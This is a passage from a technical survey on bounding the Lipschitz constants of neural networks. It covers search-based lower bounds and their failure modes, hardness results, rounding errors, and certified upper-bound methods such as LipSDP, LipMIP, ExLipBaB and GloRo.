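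A staircase with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep, narrow ramps. If each ramp takes up one part in 100 billion of a step, it is 100 billion times as steep as the straight line that the staircase approximates. CLEVER's 512,000 samples around a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, so the chance that any of them falls on a ramp this narrow is below 2 per cent, and the estimated constant is almost certain to be zero.

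The gradients in a pair search would also be zero, so the search could not move from its starting pair. That pair would still give a useful lower bound, because the staircase hardly changes the logits at the two images.

Goodfellow, who summed up his objection as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", added that rounding in computer arithmetic can unintentionally have a similar effect. For example, a sigmoid unit with a very large input has a slope so small that the computer stores it as zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so its user cannot tell a robust network from a failed measurement.

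Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network works. Someone who knows that the network contains a staircase function can apply it as usual when computing outputs but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. Weng and colleagues also argued that CLEVER avoids one common source of vanishing gradients by using logits instead of probabilities, and that its many random samples are likely to fall outside a small area of masked gradients around an image.

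They tested the remedy on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. One reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The CLEVER scores fell by 19 to 28 per cent, whereas they should have risen sharply if masking still distorted the estimates. The average scores also stayed below the average distances at which attacks had succeeded.

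The reply works for masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. The reply offers no way to detect masking that nobody has noticed. The remedy also changes what CLEVER measures, because it uses the gradients of the network behind the staircase instead of those of the complete system. That is sensible for judging whether preprocessing has made a classifier more robust, but the resulting number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the complete system.

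## How the search can report too little or too much

In exact arithmetic, every difference quotient is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the largest one a search finds may be only a small fraction of that constant. On a computer, rounding errors can push a quotient above the constant, so that it is no longer a lower bound.

### A narrow bump

Take the function $t$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and add a triangular bump that starts at $a$, rises with slope 100 over a distance of 0.0005 and falls back to zero at the same rate. The sum has slope 101 on the rising side of the bump, −99 on the falling side and 1 everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 101. A ReLU network with four hidden units computes it exactly:

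$$f(t)=\sigma(t)+100\,\sigma(t-a)-200\,\sigma(t-a-0.0005)+100\,\sigma(t-a-0.001),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU.

If both points in a pair lie outside the bump, their quotient is exactly 1, even when the bump lies between them. The slope at both points is also 1, so the gradient of the quotient is zero and the search never moves either point.

With 100 random starting pairs, the search draws 200 points. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the bump, so the chance that at least one does is $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18 per cent. Even then the pair search may fail. Suppose the bump is near the middle of the interval and one point lands in it. If the other point is to the left of the first, the bump raises the quotient above 1. Very small gradient steps then move the first point to the peak and the second to the foot of the bump, where the quotient is 101. If the other point is to the right,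 the bump usually lowers the quotient, so the search moves the first point back out and ends at 1. The chance of success is therefore about 10 per cent. With Adam's default step of 0.001, the chance is practically zero because the first step moves the point a full bump's width, which takes it out of the bump.

Computing the slope at all 200 starting points is a precaution that takes little extra time. Any point in the bump has a slope of 101 or −99, so this check detects the bump whenever at least one starting point lands there, which has a probability of 18 per cent. With 1,500 pairs, the probability rises to 95 per cent.

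Every failed run here returns exactly 1, so agreement between restarts does not show that the search worked. The layer-product bound for this network is about 490. Trusting the failed search would suggest that this bound could be about 490 times too large, when it is actually less than five times too large.

### Steep regions in many dimensions

More restarts solve the problem of missed steep regions when the network has one input, but not when it has many. A steep region that covers 0.1 per cent of each input's range fills a millionth of the input space when there are two inputs, and $10^{-30}$ of it when there are ten. On MNIST, even a region that covers 90 per cent of every pixel's range fills only $0.9^{784}$ of the space, or about $10^{-36}$, so uniformly random points will practically never land in it.

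A steep region does not shrink like this if the bump depends on only one pixel. The bump then forms a slab that stretches across the whole input space, and a random point is as likely to land in it with 784 inputs as with one. To confine a steep region in every direction, a network has to combine many conditions. A second hidden layer can do this with a unit that switches on only when many first-layer units have the right values.

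Leino and colleagues start the search from test images, which helps if the steep regions lie near the data. The global constant also covers regions far from any image, where these starting points help little.

### What the hardness results rule out

Complexity theory shows that, under assumptions most computer scientists accept, no efficient search can avoid such failures for every network.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at most a given number. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer this question correctly for all such networks in time polynomial in the length of the network's description.

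A special case shows where the difficulty comes from. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study networks of the form $f(x)=\sum_r\sigma(a_r\cdot x)$, which simply add up their hidden units. In each linear region, some of the units are on, and the gradient is the sum of their weight vectors $a_r$. The Lipschitz constant turns out to be the length of the longest sum that any subset of the weight vectors can produce:

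$$K=\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\Big\|\sum_{r=1}^n s_r a_r\Big\|_2.$$

A set of 100 hidden units has about $10^{30}$ subsets. These networks are convex, so finding their minimum is easy, but Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is still NP-complete. Restricting the inputs to the unit ball does not make the problem easier.

A search that found even half of the exact constant would be informative, but Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee anything close to this. For any $c>0$, no such algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of order $d^{1-c}$, where $d$ is the size of the network's description. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. It applies when the distance between inputs is the sum of the absolute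 changes or the largest single change, but not when it is the Euclidean distance.

The proof turns a graph into a network with one input and one second-layer unit per vertex. A vertex's unit is active only if its own input is close to 1 or above and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1 or below. Neighbouring vertices therefore never have active units at the same time, so the active units mark an independent set, which is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The sum of the absolute slopes is at most the number of active units and can reach it, so its maximum is the size of the largest independent set. Even a rough approximation of that size is hard to compute. Each unit is the many-dimensional version of the bump, flat except where many inputs have the right values at once.

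*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger result that includes the Euclidean norm. For ReLU networks with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any factor. The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network with two hidden layers. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, for the networks in the proof, the constant is positive. An algorithm whose lower bound was always at least a billionth of the constant could therefore tell the two cases apart.

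This means that, unless P = NP, any deterministic search will fail to find a quotient above zero in polynomial time for some non-constant networks. The same conclusion holds for a search with random restarts, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

Several recent results show limits on exact algorithms even for networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues show that, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, any algorithm that computes the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer exactly must have a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Checking every linear region is therefore close to the best possible method. With 100 hidden units, there are at most 5,051 regions for two inputs but about 19 trillion for ten. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants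 for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves the same kind of limit for input convex networks. It also lists three other independent proofs for the Euclidean case, one of which an AI pipeline produced.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant can be hard even for a network with one input, if the network is deep enough. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has an approximation ratio below 22/21 for all ReLU networks with a single input. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time search can guarantee a lower bound above about 95.5 per cent of the constant for all such networks. Their proof uses the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it $n$ times divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ linear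 pieces, one for each way of setting $n$ logical variables to true or false, so with 50 variables each piece is less than $10^{-15}$ wide.

For convex networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues also cite a positive result, a randomised algorithm that gets within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the constant with a probability of about 63 per cent. Its running time contains the factor $(1+2/\varepsilon)^d$, where $d$ is now the number of inputs. For an accuracy of 10 per cent, this factor is 441 with two inputs and about 17 trillion with ten, so the algorithm is too slow for images.

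The hardness results all concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient search with a guarantee for every network, but a simple search may still find the exact constant of a particular trained network. The networks in the proofs have carefully chosen weights, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces similar ones. However, even when a search finds the exact constant, it does not prove that the value is exact.

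Jordan and Dimakis make this asymmetry precise for the largest-change distance. For the networks they consider, deciding whether the constant is at least $k$ is NP-complete, so a yes answer always has a short proof, such as an input with a steep enough gradient. Deciding whether it is at most $k$ is coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that yes answers to such problems do not always have short proofs.

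### Rounding errors

Neural networks commonly run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. Near 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are $2^{-20}$, or about 0.00000095, apart, so rounding can change a logit of that size by up to half that amount. The quotient of a margin uses four logits, two at each input, and their rounding errors can total 0.0000019. If the inputs are 0.000001 apart, these errors can raise the quotient by as much as 1.9, so a margin with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could appear to have a quotient of 2.9. At a distance of 0.01, the same errors add at most 0.00019.

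The errors also grow with the size of the logits. Adding 990 to every logit leaves the margins unchanged, but single-precision numbers are 64 times as far apart near 1,000 as near 10. At a distance of 0.000001, rounding the four logits could then add 122 to the quotient. These figures include only the final rounding of each logit. The computer also rounds after most of the thousands of additions and multiplications used to compute each logit, so the total error can be larger.

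The distance between the inputs is much less of a problem. The search evaluates the network at the exact numbers stored in memory, and subtracting two nearby stored numbers usually gives their exact difference.

Taking the maximum over many pairs is harmless in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it tends to select pairs whose errors raise the quotient. A search with 100 runs of 7,500 steps computes about 750,000 quotients, so it has many chances to find a large error. The risk is greatest when the search moves the two inputs very close together. This happens in smooth networks, where the quotient often approaches its supremum only as the inputs merge, and in ReLU networks whose steepest region is very narrow.

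One remedy is to ignore pairs closer than a minimum distance. For a quotient of 10 and logits near 10, a distance of at least 0.00002 keeps the final rounding error below 1 per cent. But this can make the search miss narrow steep regions. In the bump example, a minimum of 0.001 reduces the largest possible quotient from 101 to 51, because the rising side is too narrow to contain an allowed pair.

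Double precision avoids most of this loss. Near 10, double-precision numbers are about $1.8\times10^{-15}$ apart, so the final rounding of four logits adds less than $4\times10^{-9}$ to a quotient over a distance of $10^{-6}$. The search can still run in single precision if the program then re-evaluates the best pairs in double precision, which takes only two forward passes per pair. Converting the stored weights and inputs to double precision does not change their values, so both evaluations approximate the same mathematical function.

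Double precision makes the error tiny but does not prove a limit on it. Interval arithmetic proves one by replacing every number with a range that is certain to contain its true value. Suppose the margin lies between 2.0000 and 2.0004 at one input and between 1.0001 and 1.0003 at the other, and the distance lies between 0.0999 and 0.1001. The smallest possible change in the margin is 0.9997 and the largest possible distance is 0.1001, so the quotient is at least 9.98, slightly below the 10 given by the midpoints of the ranges.

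For ReLU and MinMax networks, a program can compute the margin exactly. The stored weights and inputs are fractions, and these networks only add, multiply and compare them, so every logit is also a fraction. The Euclidean distance may not be a fraction because it involves a square root, but the program can compare squares instead. For example, to check that a quotient is at least 8, it can check that the squared change in the margin is at least 64 times the squared distance. Exact arithmetic is far too slow for a search with 1.5 million forward passes but may be practical for one final pair.

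These remedies all concern the function that the weights define in exact arithmetic, and the upper bound usually concerns the same function. Strictly speaking, the computer evaluates a staircase function with very small steps, like the one in the dispute over gradient masking, which has no useful Lipschitz constant.

### Pairs outside the domain

A correct quotient can also be too high for the domain, as when a global search leaves the valid pixel range. In a local search on images, both inputs often have to lie in the ball around $x_0$ and have pixel values between 0 and 1. The program can project onto the ball and set out-of-range pixels to 0 or 1 in either order. The projection moves an input straight towards $x_0$, which is itself a valid image, so a valid input stays valid. Setting out-of-range pixels to 0 or 1 never moves an input farther from $x_0$, so an input in the ball stays there.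 Rounding may still leave the result slightly outside the ball, but using a slightly smaller radius in the projection prevents this.

Digital images form an even smaller domain, because each pixel normally has only 256 possible values. Suppose $t$ in the bump example is the brightness of a single pixel. Neighbouring brightness levels are 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, which is more than the width of the whole bump. Even if one level falls exactly on the peak, the largest quotient between two levels is 13.75. The lower bound of 101 on the continuous function's Lipschitz constant therefore does not hold when the inputs are restricted to stored images.

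A mismatch in units has a similar effect. Many programs rescale pixels before passing them to the network. If a program divides the pixel values by 0.25, an upper bound of 10 for the rescaled inputs corresponds to 40 for the original pixels. A search over the original pixels might correctly find a quotient of 30, which would appear to refute the bound of 10.

### Tests on known constants

Running the search on a function whose constant is already known can show whether it reports too little or too much. A linear classifier is the simplest test, since its margin has constant $\|u-v\|_2$. If the search reports more than this, apart from rounding error, the program is faulty or uses different units. Luo and colleagues ran a similar check on activation functions, using gradient ascent to confirm the constants they had derived. For softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, they had derived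 1/2, while earlier literature had given 1.

Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, built deep ReLU networks with known Lipschitz constants. Their first method trained a network towards a chosen constant. They tried it on six-layer networks with 30 units per layer and a smooth activation function. The results followed the targets, but the method did not guarantee this, so they used a second method for the tests.

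In the second method, each layer preserves length in one direction and shrinks vectors in its other main directions by random factors between 0 and 1. Each layer maps its length-preserving direction onto the next layer's. Piat and colleagues also choose the signs so that the output along this direction has no negative entries, and the ReLU therefore leaves it unchanged. A vector along the first layer's length-preserving direction passes through the whole network without losing length, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 1. It is also at most 1, because no layer can stretch a vector.

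They tested four algorithms on networks of different widths and depths, always with as many inputs as units per layer, and ran each test once. They present the results as colour maps without stating the errors as numbers:

| Algorithm | Type of result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for large difference quotients | Lower bound | Worse as the number of inputs grew, but hardly affected by depth |
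| SeqLip with a greedy optimiser | Estimate | Rarely accurate |
| SeqLip with a genetic optimiser | Estimate | Close to 1 on small networks, worse as the number of weights grew |
| LipSDP-Network | Intended upper bound | Close to 1, but feasible only for small networks |

SeqLip bounds the Lipschitz constant by choosing the worst combination of active units between successive layers. Its result is an upper bound only if the optimiser finds the true worst case. The two versions of SeqLip differed only in their optimiser, so the greedy version's poor results come from an incomplete search rather than the formula. Piat and colleagues describe LipSDP-Network as a true upper bound, but Pauli and colleagues had refuted that variant in 2020.

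Random search unsurprisingly does worse as the number of inputs grows, because the line between two random points rarely follows the steepest direction. A gradient search can move the points so that the line is closer to that direction, but Piat and colleagues did not test one.

They warn that their networks are unusually easy to search, because the steepest direction of the first layer is also the steepest direction of the whole network. An algorithm that fails on them probably has a serious weakness, but one that succeeds may still miss a narrow bump in a harder network.

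A harder test would be to plant a steep region in the network under study. For a point $c$ in the input space, one could add to a margin the cone

$$b(x)=\max\big(0,\;h-B\,\|x-c\|_2\big),$$

which has slope $B$ within distance $h/B$ of $c$ and is zero elsewhere. If the original margin has a certified upper bound of 10 and $B$ is 100, the new constant is at least 90, so a search that reports much less has missed the cone. Repeating the test with smaller values of $h$ would show how small a steep region the search can still find, and moving $c$ away from the test images would show how far from the data it can find one.

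## Certified upper bounds and exact computation

The simplest certified upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Methods that account for how the layers act together give tighter bounds but require more computation. For networks with a few dozen hidden units, a program can compute the constant exactly.

### The layer-product bound

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds fixed offsets and applies an activation function. The offsets cancel when we compare two inputs. The matrix stretches the difference between them by at most its norm $\|W\|_2$, and ReLU and MinMax never lengthen it. If one layer at most triples a difference and the next at most doubles it, the two together multiply it by at most six. For weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_\ell$, therefore,

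$$K\le\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_\ell\|_2.$$

For a margin, a difference of two rows replaces the last matrix. The calculation needs only one norm per layer.

A small network shows why the layer-product bound is usually so loose. Let $f(x)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. This function equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)$ and has norm $\sqrt2$. The last layer has matrix $(1,-1)$, whose norm is also $\sqrt2$, so the layer-product bound is 2.

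To reach this bound, a change would have to pass through both ReLUs at full length, but at least one of the two units is always off. When $x$ goes from 1 to 2, the hidden units go from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$, and neither layer lengthens the change. When $x$ goes from −1 to 1, they go from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The first layer and the ReLUs together shrink this change by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the last layer then stretches it by $\sqrt2$, the most it can.

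The error grows with depth. Applying $f$ ten times in a row still gives $x$, but the layer-product bound is $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

The bound is also loose when successive layers stretch different directions. Suppose the first matrix multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and leaves the second alone, while the next matrix does the reverse. Each matrix has norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100, but with ReLUs between the matrices, no change in the input grows more than tenfold.

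### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP bounds all the layers together. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the slope of a ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1. If the input of hidden unit $k$ changes by $\Delta v_k$ and its output by $\Delta z_k$, then

$$\Delta z_k(\Delta v_k-\Delta z_k)\ge0.$$

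For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest number $\rho$ for which some non-negative weights $\lambda_k$ satisfy

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2-\|\Delta y\|_2^2\;\ge\;2\sum_k\lambda_k\,\Delta z_k(\Delta v_k-\Delta z_k)$$

for all possible changes $\Delta x$ in the input and $\Delta z$ in the hidden units. Here $\Delta y$ is the change in the output. The right-hand side is never negative for a real network, so $\|\Delta y\|_2\le\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic, which turns the requirement into a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Finding the smallest $\rho$ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

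LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight $\lambda_k$ for each hidden unit, and LipSDP-Layer uses one for each layer. In the example with layer product 100, LipSDP-Neuron gives 10, the exact constant, and LipSDP-Layer gives 50.5. The third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints for pairs of units. Pauli and colleagues refuted this variant.

For $\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)$, all three variants still give 2, because their constraints allow both units to have slope 1 at the same time, even though one unit is off whenever the other is on.

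LipSDP-Neuron's running time grows quickly with width. For one hidden layer, it took 5 seconds with 500 units, 82 seconds with 1,500 and 735 seconds with 3,000. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of five layers, bounded each block and multiplied the results. For a network with 500 layers of 100 units, this took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. But multiplying the blocks' bounds brings back the looseness of the layer product wherever two blocks meet.

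Fazlyab and colleagues also report that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants of MNIST networks. As evidence, they compare the bounds with the norm of the product $W_\ell\cdots W_1$, which they call a lower bound. For a ReLU network, this product equals the Jacobian only at inputs where every unit is active, and such inputs may not exist. For example, the network $\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product is 2, so the norm of the product is not a lower bound in general. The comparison therefore can't show that their bounds are tight, though they may well be.

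### Using a small region

Restricting the inputs to a small region can determine which units are on. If $x$ stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the first unit of $\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)$ is always on and the second is always off. The network is then linear, and the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant falls from 2 to the exact value, 1.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* combines this idea with semidefinite programming. It goes through the network one layer at a time and bounds how fast the input of each unit can change. If a unit's input is 3 at the centre of a ball of radius 1 and changes at a rate of at most 2, it stays between 1 and 5, so the ReLU has slope 1 throughout the ball. The method then solves a small semidefinite program with these narrower slope ranges and passes a matrix of results to the next layer. Computation time grows linearly with depth. A cruder version replaces the semidefinite programs with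 a formula and takes almost no time.

The largest networks in the experiments had random weights and 70 layers of 120 units each. LipSDP exceeded the limit of one hour per network unless it split the networks. On a network with 40 layers of 100 units, the most accurate local bound was more than ten million times smaller than the bound from LipSDP with splitting. Part of this gap is a difference between the constants themselves, because LipSDP bounds the global constant and the function may be far steeper outside the local region.

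Another experiment used a random network with 30 layers of 128 units and a layer-product bound of 31 billion. As the ball shrank, the local bounds fell to nearly 0.0015, the gradient norm at the ball's centre. That norm is a lower bound on the local constant, so the bounds were almost exact in the smallest balls. A random network this deep is nearly flat in places, and local bounds improve less on the layer-product bound in trained networks. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, the local bounds made the average certified radius 6.14 times as large as the layer-product bound did.

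Solvers work with finite precision, so they can return a solution that slightly violates the matrix condition and therefore does not prove an upper bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* checks the condition after each layer and switches to a simpler variant if it fails.

Bound propagation avoids semidefinite programs altogether. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, proceed as follows:

1. Compute a range for the input of every hidden unit over the region.
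2. Turn each range into a range for the unit's slope. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is always positive, 0 if always negative, and otherwise anything from 0 to 1.
3. Work backwards from the output, multiplying weights by slope ranges, to get an upper and a lower limit for every entry of the Jacobian.
4. Take the larger absolute value of the two limits for each entry. The norm of the resulting matrix is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

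The ranges don't reflect dependencies between units. If two units always switch on together and contribute 5 and −4 to a slope, the slope is always 0 or 1, but the calculation gives a range from −4 to 5. RecurJac reduces this problem by finding units whose worst-case slope is clear from the bounds on other layers. It fixes those slopes and merges the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves a shallower network to bound. Zhang and colleagues report local bounds up to a hundred times smaller than those of Fast-Lip, an earlier method without this step. This step multiplies the computation by at most the number of layers.

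### Exact computation with integer programming

Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local constants with LipMIP, which describes the network's output and gradient with linear constraints. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. The backward pass multiplies this variable by another number, and linear inequalities can express the product exactly if that number has known limits. A mixed-integer solver then finds the largest gradient norm in the region. LipMIP works when the distance between inputs is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, but not for Euclidean distance.

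The table compares LipMIP with four upper bounds on the same networks that Jordan and Dimakis used to test CLEVER. The networks have three hidden layers, with 60 hidden units in total for MNIST and 70 for the synthetic data. Each percentage is how far the bound exceeded the exact constant.

| Method | Time on MNIST (seconds) | Excess on MNIST | Excess on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 69.2 | 0% | 0% |
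| LipLP | 0.23 | 39% | 362% |
| Fast-Lip | 0.002 | 63% | 388% |
| LipSDP | 20.6 | 114% | 39% |
| Layer product | under 0.001 | 213% | 997% |

LipLP is LipMIP with the 0-or-1 variables allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. The comparison disadvantages LipSDP and the layer product because they bound the global constant for Euclidean distance, while the exact values are local and use another distance. Even so, LipSDP came closest to the exact values on the synthetic networks, where the region was the whole unit cube. Many units could switch on and off in that region, so the methods that rely on narrow ranges lost their advantage.

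LipMIP's running time varied greatly, with a standard deviation as large as its mean on MNIST. If the user stops LipMIP early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

### Branch and bound

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes exact constants for Euclidean distance too, and it handles any piecewise linear network, including those with MinMax. The method extends LipBaB, a 2021 algorithm for ReLU networks, and reproduced four constants that the LipBaB paper had reported to more than ten decimal places.

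ExLipBaB keeps a list of regions that together cover the inputs not yet ruled out, each with an upper bound from interval calculations like RecurJac's. It repeatedly splits the region with the largest upper bound according to the state of one undecided unit. Once a region has no undecided units, the network is linear there, and one matrix norm gives the region's exact constant. ExLipBaB discards any region whose upper bound is below the best lower bound so far, and it finishes when the largest remaining upper bound equals that lower bound. On $\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)$, a split at zero gives two regions, both with slope 1.

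The next table gives global constants for small networks that predict a number from tabular data, such as the quality of a wine from its chemistry.

| Data and layer sizes | Activation | Layer product | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9–16–16–1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, 9–16–16–1 | MinMax | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 minutes |
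| Wine, 11–12–12–1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, 11–12–12–1 | MinMax | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2 seconds |
| Bike sharing, 13–20–16–8–3 | ReLU | 30,848 | none valid | 10,802 | 11 hours |

LipSDP's bound was within 6 per cent of the exact constant in three cases but almost twice the constant in another, so users can't assume it is nearly exact. The 11.22 figure comes from LipSDP-Network, which has been refuted, so although the figure lies just above the exact value, the method doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

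ExLipBaB had not finished after 24 hours on the bike-sharing network with MinMax instead of ReLU, although the network has only 44 hidden units. Restricting the input region can shorten the computation. For a larger MinMax network for the wine data, computing the global constant of 4.23 took 6 minutes. With every input limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, computing the local constant of 3.32 took 5 seconds.

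ExLipBaB discards regions by comparing them with a lower bound, so Splittgerber tested whether a good initial bound would save work. The test first computed the gradient norm at 5 million grid points, which is only about four values for each of the 11 inputs. For the larger wine network with MinMax, the grid gave a lower bound of 1.629, less than 40 per cent of the Lipschitz constant, and kept just one region off the list. For the smaller wine network with ReLU, it gave 1.677, or 96 per cent of the constant. This made the list much shorter, but ExLipBaB needed exactly as many steps as before.

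ExLipBaB always splits the region with the largest upper bound, so it must split every region whose bound exceeds the true constant, however good the lower bound is. Discarding regions with smaller upper bounds early saves memory but no steps, because the search would never have split them. A good lower bound saves time only if the user accepts an approximate answer. With a lower bound of 1.677, the search could stop as soon as the upper bound fell to 1.84, and the result would be at most 10 per cent too large.

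### Computing the norm of one layer

Even the layer-product bound depends on a calculation that can give a wrong result. The usual way to find the norm of a matrix $W$ is the power method, or power iteration. It starts with a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces $v$ with $W^{\mathsf T}Wv$ and rescales it to length 1, then returns $\|Wv\|_2/\|v\|_2$. Each step turns $v$ further towards the direction $W$ stretches most.

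The reported ratio is the layer's difference quotient between $v$ and zero, ignoring offsets and activation. Like every difference quotient, it can't exceed the Lipschitz constant. The power method therefore produces a lower bound, which is too small if the method stops early. If the starting vector is orthogonal to the steepest direction, the method may never find that direction.

Gram iteration bounds $\|W\|_2$ from above using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than $\|W\|_2$. Starting from $M_0=W$, it computes $M_{i+1}=M_i^{\mathsf T}M_i$, which squares every singular value. After $n$ steps, the $2^n$-th root of the Frobenius norm of $M_n$ is an upper bound on $\|W\|_2$. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the Frobenius norm.

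Take a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, so that its norm is 2, and start the power method at $(0.1,1)$:

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 2.000002 |

Small errors add up across layers. If the power method underestimates the spectral norm of each of eight layers by 1 per cent, the product of the norms is almost 8 per cent too low. Gram iteration avoids this but needs more computation per step, because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

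### Errors in GloRo's program

Tobler and colleagues traced GloRo's false certificates on their manipulated MNIST model to the rescaling step of the power method. To avoid dividing by zero, the program divides the vector by its length plus $10^{-9}$. This is harmless for ordinary weights. But if a layer's weights are so small that $W^{\mathsf T}Wv$ is shorter than $10^{-9}$, the rescaled vector is too short, and it shrinks further with every step. For a layer with the single weight $10^{-5}$, the program computed a norm of $9.43\times10^{-6}$, about 6 per cent too low. The error was far larger in the manipulated model, where Tobler and colleagues had halved one layer's weights many times.

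They found two more errors. For weights near $10^{-38}$, close to the smallest that single precision normally stores, rounding reduced the computed constants to zero, and the program certified every prediction at every radius. The other error is in the final comparison of logits, where the program should exclude only the predicted class when it looks for the next-highest logit, but it excluded every class tied for the highest. If all the logits are equal, no class is left to compare, and the program certifies the input at any radius, although the slightest change could alter the prediction. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 models. A search for steep pairs can't detect this last error, because the Lipschitz bounds may be correct.

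To rule out such mistakes, they wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs. The certifier uses the row-difference bound and computes the norms of the earlier layers by Gram iteration in exact fractions. It truncates intermediate results to 16 decimal places and adds a proven bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which also approaches its answer from above.

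They then trained an MNIST model with eight hidden layers of 128 units in the normal GloRo way. The verified certifier took 17 minutes to compute the bounds and certified 95.74 per cent of the test images at radius 0.3. GloRo's program certified 95.76 per cent, so its flaws hardly mattered for this model. Attacks showed that at most 97.46 per cent of the predictions were robust. For a CIFAR-10 model, computing the bounds took 19 hours. At radius 0.141, the verified certifier certified 46.12 per cent of the images, 0.30 percentage points fewer than GloRo's program.

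The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's program good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

### Refuting a claimed upper bound

If an empirical lower bound exceeds a claimed upper bound, the upper bound is wrong, provided that both apply to the same function and inputs, both use the same distance and units, and rounding can't explain the difference.

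For the wine network with ReLU, LipSDP-Network gave a supposed upper bound of 1.30. The grid search found a gradient norm of 1.677 in less than 3 seconds, which was enough to refute the bound without the exact calculation. On the bike-sharing network, LipSDP-Network gave 5,895, little more than half the exact constant. Splittgerber calls the wine result implausible and suggests that the solver had not converged properly on the bike-sharing network. The faulty lemma behind LipSDP-Network could explain both results.

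A refutation shows that there is a mistake, but not whether it is in the theorem, the solver or the code. A program can also contain a serious error that no search will reveal. Suppose the correct layer product is 10 and the true constant is 5. If a bug makes the program report 6, that is still a valid upper bound, so no pair of inputs can refute it. The same bug would produce false certificates for a network whose constant is 9.

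Programs that compute upper bounds are best tested on networks where the correct bound equals the true Lipschitz constant. The test networks of Piat and colleagues are suitable because every layer has norm 1 and so does the whole network. If a program returns an upper bound of 0.99 for such a network, a pair of inputs along the steepest direction proves the bound wrong.

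## How far apart the lower and upper bounds lie

In an ordinarily trained network, the layer-product upper bound can be thousands of times larger than the steepest slope a search finds. Including the bound in the training objective brings the two values much closer together. Leino and colleagues measured both values in their GloRo Nets, which are trained this way, and in standard networks with the same layer sizes.

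### The GloRo measurements

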